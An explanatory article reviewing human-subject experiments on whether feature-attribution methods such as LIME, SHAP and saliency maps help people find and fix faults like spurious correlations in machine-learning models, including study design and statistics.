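# Do feature-attribution explanations help people debug machine-learning models? The human-subject experiments

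## What are feature attributions, and what counts as debugging with them?

A feature attribution gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns of a patient's record. For an image, people usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called an attribution map or saliency map. Most of the standard methods date from 2013 to 2017, and their inventors recommended them for debugging, among other uses. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), for instance, lists debugging as one use of its method. Researchers have run a series of experiments with human subjects to test whether people who look at these scores find more faults.

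Feature attributions might be expected to help with debugging because a model can do very well on its test data for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. Such a leak inflates the accuracy figures, so they can't expose it. An attribution would list the patient ID among the reasons for the prediction, and a doctor would presumably notice the problem.

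### From training to attribution

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in pixels, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. To train it, developers repeatedly run labelled examples through it, use a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Learning any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss, even if the pattern has nothing to do with what the label names. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, a classifier can get as low a loss by detecting snow as by detecting wolves. Snow is then a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

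An attribution method starts from the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the input becomes the thing under study.

Take a wolf detector so small that it has only two inputs, snow and fur, each between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{wolf}} = 2 \times \text{snow} + 0.5 \times \text{fur}$$

A photograph in which the snow and fur features both equal 1 scores 2.5. Snow contributes 2 of those points, so it receives 80 per cent of the attribution and fur receives 20. A developer who sees 80 per cent on snow has good reason to worry. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect the products of weight and feature value when they debug linear models.

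Even here, the 80 per cent depends on the choice to compare the photograph with one that has no snow and no fur. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the average input instead. For a linear model with independent features, each contribution is then the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the average photograph in the collection has snow at 0.9 and fur at 0.2, snow gets 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and fur gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Snow's share drops to a third, although the model and the photograph are the same. Both figures are valid, since the first divides up the difference between scores of 2.5 and 0, and the second the difference between 2.5 and 1.9. But a developer would find the 80 per cent much more alarming.

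### How the methods work

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so something has to stand in for it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. For an image $x$ and a class $c$ with score $S_c$, the gradient map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A pixel gets a large value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values and, for colour images, keep the largest one across the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

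Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a human eye, and so they averaged it over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and that using more than about 50 copies changed little. They could not determine whether the speckle came from the method or reflected something true about the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which smooths its own maps with nearly the same settings, still treats this as uncertain. This is a problem for debugging because smoothing might remove either clutter or part of what the model really computes.

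The gradient has another weakness, which is that it only registers small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit at all, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually an all-black one), adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

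$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the input receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path approximate the integral to within 5 per cent.

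With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any black pixel, so the pixel receives no attribution however heavily the network relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value. If black is coded as 0, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Integrated Gradients does have strong mathematical support. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several sets of axioms that single it out, but adds that each set fixes the path and the class of admissible methods in advance.

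The human-subject experiments also use methods that work differently:

- LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on versions close to the original, and that linear model's weights are the attribution.
- SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes as each one enters, and averages over all possible orders (or, in practice, estimates that average from samples).
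- Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, usually works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some visual pattern. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score, adds the channels up and keeps only the positive part, which gives a blob of heat and no fine detail (14 × 14 cells in the networks they used).
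- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards layer by layer, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the shares arrive at the pixels. Different splitting rules make different variants.

These remain current tools, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the gradient map and Grad-CAM one after the other. They all leave the user to choose details that can matter. With LIME, the user must choose what replaces a removed patch. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that filling a patch of snow with its own average colour produces an off-white tile that still resembles snow, so the snow is largely still there. The way the finished map is coloured matters too. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels can make a map almost entirely black unless their values are capped, and they cap them at the 99th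 percentile.

Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare two maps without a human viewer. It slides a small window over both images, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it, and averages the results into one score, with 1 for identical images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing SSIM, and report that a map of random noise scores about 0.000003 against the real ones. Two maps with a high SSIM look alike, but they can still rank the pixels in unrelated orders. Adebayo and colleagues took gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two models, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two sets of maps had an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001.

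### Kinds of fault

Adebayo and colleagues define a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that causes a model to make wrong predictions or learn associations that lead to errors. They classify bugs by where in the pipeline the contamination enters.

Data contamination is a fault in the training set. To create a spurious signal, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. To check that the network had learned to rely on the backgrounds, they showed it backgrounds without animals, and it matched 97 per cent of them to the animal they had been paired with. To create wrong labels, they flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images.

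Model contamination is a defect in the model's weights. For example, a bug in the code might reset some of them to their starting values after training. The researchers imitated this on VGG-16, a standard image network, by re-initialising its layers one after another from the top down. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input, when the training data and weights are sound. The model might receive an out-of-distribution image, one unlike anything in its training data, such as a dog of a breed that isn't among its classes. It might also receive an image that was pre-processed differently from the training images.

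Some of these faults are much easier to catch without an attribution than others. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that re-initialised weights make the predictions wrong, so monitoring loss and accuracy is enough to catch them. They consider the interesting faults to be those where the model is right for the wrong reasons. The bird network had such a fault, as did the wolf-and-husky classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to rely on snow. Accuracy looks fine in these cases as long as the test photographs share the bias of the training photographs. This view seems correct, and it considerably narrows the claim for attributions, since an attribution map can add little in an experiment where the planted fault is visible in the predictions.

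### What a person has to do with the map

Debugging a model includes noticing that something is wrong, identifying the cause, deciding whether the model is fit to deploy, and repairing it. Someone who succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the next.

Feature attributions can suggest that a model has a problem without revealing the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and saw that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They found the cause only when they examined the network's architecture, which failed to combine the features of atoms and atom pairs fully, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds all contributed identically. In another of their cases, the attributions came close to identifying the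 cause on their own, by showing that a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

An attribution map can help someone find a fault only if it contains evidence of that fault, and for some faults it doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for the same training image from two models, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, so someone looking at the map would have little chance of spotting the wrong label. Guided Backpropagation (a relative of the gradient map) and some variants of LRP produced nearly the same map after researchers re-initialised the network's upper layers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs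 "retro", because the sepia isn't in any particular patch.

Most of the maps marked the planted backgrounds. Compared with a reference mask weighted by each method's own attribution for the background alone, the maps had an SSIM of 0.78 to 0.98. Against a plainer mask that put all the weight on the background and none on the animal, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Adebayo and colleagues count both comparisons as evidence that the methods identify the fault, although the second is weaker evidence than the first.

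One reason people with feature attributions may still miss a fault is that they never look at an affected example. Idahl and colleagues planted a fault in a film-review classifier by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie", so the model treated the word as praise. Its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5 per cent, no better than chance, and its attributions clearly highlighted the word. But the fault affected fewer than 3.3 per cent of the examples. Someone who inspects 20 random reviews has at best a 49 per cent chance of seeing even one affected review (1 − 0.967²⁰), and it is easy to overlook one highlighted "movie" among ordinary-looking explanations.

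A map that highlights the background isn't proof of a fault, because context can be legitimate evidence. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlights the leaf under a cabbage butterfly as well as the butterfly, and they accept that the setting may contribute to the prediction. A map also doesn't show which property of a region matters. If it highlights snow, the model could be responding to whiteness, low contrast or the lower edge of the picture. The viewer also has to rule out the attribution method as the source of an odd result. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

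To decide whether to deploy a model, people must also judge how much reliance on the background is too much, which the map doesn't show. A low threshold leads them to reject sound models, which is a false alarm, while a high one leads them to deploy the snow detector. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants saw maps that marked the planted backgrounds and were still unsure about the model.

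Repairing the model is a separate task. A developer who has correctly identified the snow as the problem must find photographs of wolves on grass, or cut the animals out of their backgrounds, then retrain the model and check that it doesn't rely on some other shortcut. The leaked patient ID is much easier to fix, because the developer can delete the column.

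## How can an experiment tell whether an explanation helps someone find a fault?

When a developer inspects a real model, nobody knows for certain what is wrong with it, so nobody can check the developer's answer. Experimenters therefore plant a fault themselves, show people the model with or without attributions, and count how many catch the fault in each case. That count can mislead, because people also catch more faults if they become more suspicious of every model.

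### Planting a fault and checking that the model learned it

Experimenters usually plant a fault by altering the training data. Idahl and colleagues call such an alteration a decoy and describe it with two numbers. If $X$ is the dataset and $X^d$ the part of it that contains the decoy, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X^d|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{productivity} = \frac{\text{examples in } X^d \text{ with the most common label}}{|X^d|}$$

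With the negative "movie" reviews gone, productivity in their film-review dataset was 1, although coverage was under 3.3 per cent.

A decoy should also look natural. In an older film-review dataset, experimenters inserted the word "text" at a random place in every positive review and "video" in every negative one. Idahl and colleagues point out that people are likely to notice the stray words in the raw sentences. They could then find the fault without any attribution, so the experiment would not test whether attributions help.

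Some models won't learn the decoy, so experimenters have to check. They can test the model on the original data, where its accuracy should drop substantially if it relies on the decoy. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a more direct check. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays from one age group, trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age, and computed a spurious score for the tag:

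$$SC = P\big(f(x + \text{tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that was paired with the tag in training. The score is the probability that adding the tag to an X-ray makes the network classify it as $j$, given that the network put it in another class without the tag. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. The lower threshold matters as much as the upper one, because if a supposedly normal model has also learned a shortcut, the experimenters will mark people wrong for correctly rejecting it.

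### Participants and instructions

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people from a university mailing list for their 2020 experiment. The participants read a consent form, a guide to the ten dog breeds the model could recognise, and an introduction to the interface. The experimenters asked them to act as quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each question, they looked at pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, rated on a five-point scale whether the model was ready for sale, and gave a reason. They answered 21 questions, plus a repeat of one as an attention check.

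Some people won't understand an explanation even after a tutorial. *CoAX* (2026), a study of forward simulation (predicting what a model will output), screened everyone with comprehension questions and excluded 165 people, leaving 335. If a study keeps confused people in, a null result may only mean that the tutorial was bad, but excluding them limits the result to those who found the tool easy enough to use, about two thirds of the people in this case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the exclusion rules in advance so that researchers can't keep dropping people until the result looks right. It also recommends using the same screen layout for every group, with a placeholder where the control group has no AI output.

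Instructions can change the result too. A peer reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 paper objected that it hadn't thoroughly discussed what participants knew about machine learning and the training data, or how the experimenters had explained the maps to them. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues varied one of these factors. They randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one group explicitly about possible spurious signals.

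### Four kinds of task

Idahl and colleagues sort earlier debugging experiments into four set-ups. In *Identify and Trust*, participants see a faulty model's predictions and explanations, or only its predictions in the control condition. The experimenters score how accurately participants identify the model's wrong reasons, and whether they would trust the model in the real world. This resembles the common situation of a developer who has one model and vaguely suspects a fault, and it measures noticing a fault separately from deciding what to do about it. But the basic version includes no sound model, so a participant who distrusts every model scores perfectly on the trust question.

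*Model Comparison* shows people explanations for two models with similar validation accuracy, only one of them faulty, and asks which they prefer. Because people have to pick one, being suspicious of both models doesn't help them, and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. But developers seldom have a sound model of similar accuracy to compare theirs with. A person might also choose correctly because one set of attribution maps looks tidier, without knowing what the fault is.

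*Identify and Improve* includes the repair. Participants mark the words or features that the model shouldn't use, the experimenters retrain the model accordingly, and the score is the change in test performance. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports a small exercise of this kind, with models that predict from human-readable concepts instead of raw pixels. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious. The score depends on the quality of the retraining as well as the person's diagnosis, so a perfect diagnosis can score badly. It also depends on the test set. If the test set contains the same shortcut as the training set, removing the shortcut may lower the accuracy and make a successful repair look like a failure.

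In *Data Contamination*, experimenters corrupt part of the training set, for instance by flipping some labels. They measure how many corrupted examples people find and how much the model improves after relabelling. The set-up suits methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction, but not attribution maps, because a wrong label barely changes them.

All four set-ups leave open which examples people see. Idahl and colleagues object that most experiments show only examples that contain the fault, which assumes that someone has already found it. If an experimenter hand-picks 20 "movie" reviews, the result can show that people recognise the fault when it is in front of them, but not that they would have come across it themselves.

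Forward simulation, the task in *CoAX*, measures how well people understand a model in general and isn't among the four. A person could predict the model's ordinary outputs very well and still miss a fault that affects one input in thirty.

### What each comparison rules out

Suppose 70 per cent of people with attribution maps reject a faulty model. They may have rejected it because they saw it call a beagle a pug. A predictions-only control group, which sees the same inputs and outputs, shows how many people would have caught the fault without the maps. Most studies include a group without explanations, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), but the 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues didn't. Every participant saw maps, so the results show how attribution methods compare with one another but not whether having maps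 helps. The experimenters asked participants for their reasons, but a peer reviewer pointed out that participants could pick only one, and that a wrong label is a more obvious reason than a strange map. The reviewer suggested using only images that the model had classified correctly, so that wrong labels couldn't reveal the fault. The 2022 study added a predictions-only group.

People may also do better, or feel more confident, just because they have something extra to look at. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) is therefore right to criticise studies that compare an explanation only with no explanation. Medical researchers give their control group a placebo and credit a treatment only with the effect beyond that of the placebo. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which people may rate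 favourably because they expect them to work.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations against a placebo. Participants classified the size of a model's error, with SHAP attributions on the screen in every condition. In one condition they also read an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and in the placebo condition they read one written for a different case. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without any text, 47.9 per cent with the real text and 45.8 per cent with the placebo, and these differences are well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without text to 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo, although the placebo's rise just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). If the experiment had measured only confidence and had no placebo, the explanations would have appeared to help.

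An oracle explanation, an artificial one built to point to the right answer, helps to interpret failures. It gives a rough upper limit on how much explanations could help, and *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included one for that purpose. If people do badly even with an oracle, a more faithful attribution method probably won't help them.

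An experiment needs a sound model to measure false alarms. In the 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rated models on a scale where 5 meant definitely ready for sale. When they saw SmoothGrad maps, they gave the sound model an average of 3.77 and the model with spurious backgrounds 1.98, a difference of about 1.8 points. When they saw Integrated Gradients maps, they gave the sound model 2.81 and rated the faulty one slightly higher, at 3.05. From the faulty model's ratings alone, Integrated Gradients might seem just to make people more lenient.

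### Scores and ratings

Many studies ask people how much they trust a model or how helpful they found an explanation, but the answers don't show whether anyone found the fault. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which 50 online workers used attribution maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

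*WebXAII* (2025) repeats the sensible advice to measure subjective matters with questionnaires and objective ones with behaviour, and ideally to collect both and check whether they agree. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI support for reading sleep recordings, made performance its primary outcome and trust, comfort and satisfaction secondary ones. That ranking is also right for debugging, because an attribution tool has failed if testers still approve the snow detector, however much they like the tool.

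Experimenters can score people's opinions about whether a model is ready for sale because they know which models are faulty. They can also check by computer whether the maps mark the planted fault. Neither measure shows whether a person noticed the fault. To find that out, experimenters have to ask people to name it, and count separately those who rejected the model for an irrelevant reason.

### More suspicious or more discerning?

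In an invented example, 400 people each judge one model. Half get a faulty model and half get a sound one. In each group, 100 people see attribution maps and 100 don't.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty model | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Reject the sound model (false alarm) | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Gap between the two | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions overall | 60% | 60% |
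| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Criterion, c | 0.55 | 0.00 |

With maps, rejections of the faulty model rose from 40 to 60 per cent, but rejections of the sound model rose by just as much. If the researchers had tested only the faulty model, they might well have reported that maps help people debug, because a standard significance test gives p ≈ 0.005 for that rise.

Signal detection theory separates the two explanations for such a rise. Imagine that each person ends up with some level of suspicion about the model in front of them. The levels for sound models form a bell curve, the levels for faulty models form another of the same width further up the scale, and people reject a model when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided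 Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The criterion c describes where the threshold lies, and a lower value means that people reject on less evidence. If $H$ is the share of faulty models that people reject, $F$ is the share of false alarms, and $Z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(H) + Z(F)\big]$$

Without maps, $Z(0.4) = -0.25$ and $Z(0.2) = -0.84$, so d′ is 0.59. With maps, $Z(0.6) = 0.25$ and $Z(0.4) = -0.25$, so d′ is 0.51. With 100 people per cell, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, much larger than the drop of 0.08. The criterion fell from 0.55 to 0, about four times the standard error of that change, so the maps made people more willing to report a fault without measurably improving their ability to tell when one was present.

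Making people more suspicious of models can help when accepting a faulty model would do far more damage than rejecting a sound one. But a company could do this more cheaply by telling its testers to be stricter than by computing attribution maps.

Explanations can shift people's threshold without a detectable change in their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others received pre-generated advice from GPT-4 that was right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with working alone, recommendations without explanations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, so people accepted a theme on less evidence. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the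 conditions. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. The participants were solving word puzzles, not debugging a model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to debugging.

### The same people or different people?

In a within-subjects design, each person works both with and without maps, while in a between-subjects design each person works in only one condition. People differ a lot in how careful and knowledgeable they are. A within-subjects design needs fewer participants because comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation. Its serious drawback for debugging is that people remember the faults they have seen. Someone who has seen a map highlight the snow will look for snow in the next model too, with or without a map. Randomising the order spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

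*CoAX* combined the two designs. Different people received different types of explanation, to avoid learning effects, and those who received an explanation answered test questions both with and without it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of explanations based on Shapley values, describes a within-subjects experiment with a no-explanation control, and uses a statistical model to separate the effect of the explanations from case difficulty, expertise and repeated exposure. Such a model can correct for general practice but not for a specific shortcut that a participant has already learned, so with planted faults it seems safer to use different people for each condition, or a new fault in every round.

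### How many people are enough?

Between-subjects experiments need many people. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true success rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed per group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

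For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent correct, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group if each gives one answer. Detecting a rise to 70 per cent takes 91 people per group, and detecting a rise to 55 per cent takes about 1,560.

Few researchers seem to do this calculation. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found that 88.2 per cent did not justify their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 88.1 per cent reported no power analysis. More than two thirds of the 220 papers nevertheless drew conclusions about users or people in general.

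Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so 400 answers from 20 people carry less information than 400 answers from 400 people. Someone who spots the snow in the first of 20 questions will probably get the other 19 right, and someone who misreads the colour scale will be wrong repeatedly. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then in a comparison between groups the 400 answers carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 83 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as coming from 400 separate people will make the result look much more certain than it is. For this reason, Benk and Miller used mixed-effects models, which estimate how much individuals differ and allow for it. The number of faults matters in a similar way. If 400 people all judge the same faulty network, the experiment has a large sample of people but has tested only one fault.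 Readers can judge these things only if the paper supplies the details, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) asks researchers to report how many people were in each group, exactly what they saw, and which statistical test was used.

Small samples also make null results hard to interpret. With 30 people per group, an experiment has only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If both groups score 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −25 to +25 points, so the maps could have greatly helped or harmed performance. *Quality Without Usefulness* has a milder form of this problem. It found no benefit from real explanations, but its interval for their effect on the odds of a correct answer runs from 0.68 to 2.28 times the baseline odds. From a baseline of 45 per cent correct, that means anywhere between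 roughly 36 and 65 per cent, so the study doesn't show that there is no benefit.

To show that maps make no practical difference, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. An interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 770 people per group, again with one answer each. Peters and Carman note that in very large samples, differences too small to matter become statistically significant. With 10,000 people per group, a rise from 50 to 52 per cent would easily be significant, but few developers would change their tools for it.

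## When have explanations helped people find or repair a fault?

The best evidence that attributions help people debug comes from experiments with small text classifiers that rely on words unrelated to their task. Most people can see that an author's name is a bad reason to classify a message as being about atheism. Once an explanation lists that name, they can tell the developers to delete the name.

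### Choosing a classifier and spotting the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with human subjects in 2016. Two used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. These posts have a serious flaw as training data, because the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those are in the atheism class. A support vector machine, a standard non-neural classifier, scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent on 1,638 web pages on the same subjects. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version. It scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so anyone judging by accuracy on the held-out posts would pick the worse classifier.

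In the first experiment, crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared the two classifiers side by side. They saw six documents, with up to six important words for each prediction, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were four conditions, with a hundred people in each. The words came from either LIME or a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, and the documents were chosen either at random or by an algorithm called submodular pick.

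Submodular pick tries to show people as many important words as possible within their inspection budget. If $W_{ij}$ is the size of the weight that LIME gives to word $j$ in document $i$, the word's overall importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The coverage of a set of documents $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

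The algorithm repeatedly adds the document that raises coverage the most. It skips any document whose important words have all appeared already, since it would not raise coverage.

People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. The experiment had no predictions-only control, but comparing LIME with the greedy method partly makes up for this. Both groups saw lists of words, so LIME's advantage must come from which words it listed. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the data's problems.

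But this fault was unusually easy to come across. Six random posts have a 77 per cent chance of including at least one with the word "Posting" (1 − 0.78⁶). For the "movie" fault that Idahl and colleagues planted, the chance with six reviews is at most 18 per cent.

The wolf-and-husky experiment tested whether people could work out what a classifier was doing. The researchers took features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network and trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten predictions without explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the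 real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

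Chance alone would rarely produce a change as large as the first. An exact test for paired data gives p < 0.003, no matter how many students switched their answers in each direction. For the drop in trust, the same test gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.09, depending on how many switched each way.

A bigger problem is that every student saw the two conditions in the same order. By the second round they had spent longer with the pictures, and being asked again can make people think their first answer missed something. A control group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown how many students work out the answer on a second look. The experiment also didn't include a classifier without a fault, so it can't measure false alarms. Still, a second look alone seems very unlikely to have doubled the number who mentioned the snow, so the experiment is good evidence that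 LIME can help people notice a shortcut.

Even here, noticing the fault didn't always go with rejecting the model. Before seeing the explanations, 17 students didn't trust the classifier but only 12 had mentioned the snow, so at least five had another reason not to trust it, perhaps the two errors. Afterwards, at least one student mentioned the snow and still trusted the classifier.

### Repairing a text classifier by hand

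Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to improve the worse newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw LIME explanations for ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked words that the classifier should stop using. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten people worked on the original classifier in the first round. Five more people then worked on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and another five on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

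Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know that those pages existed. Choosing documents by submodular pick again worked better than choosing them at random. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of the workers had selected 174 of them. This agreement suggests that people were recognising bad words rather than deleting at random, but it doesn't show that they needed LIME to find them. Counting words in the training data would also reveal that "Posting" occurs almost entirely in one class, so a group given a list of such words would have been a useful comparison.

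Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) included a group without explanations in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. They recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Everyone started with the same ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The 37 people in the control group could only label more messages. The other 40 could also see which words had led to each prediction, and could add words, remove them or change their importance by dragging bars.

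The classifier was naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each word is in each folder and multiplies these probabilities together. EluciDebug could therefore show the actual terms of the calculation, with no approximation like LIME's. For word $w$ and folder $c$, the probability is

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

Here $F_{wc}$ is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and $p_{wc}$ is a constant, normally 1, that prevents a probability of zero. When a user drags a bar up, the program increases $p_{wc}$, which has the same effect as adding occurrences of the word. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 20 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" occurs twice. The probability of "goalie" is then (1 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 0.10. If the user raises the constant for "goalie" to 7, the probability becomes (7 + 2)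 / (16 + 20) = 0.25.

Kulesza and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. People with explanations and editing tools reached an average of 0.85, compared with 0.77 in the control group, although they labelled fewer messages (47 each, against 182). Each of their actions improved F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points, about twice as much as in the control group.

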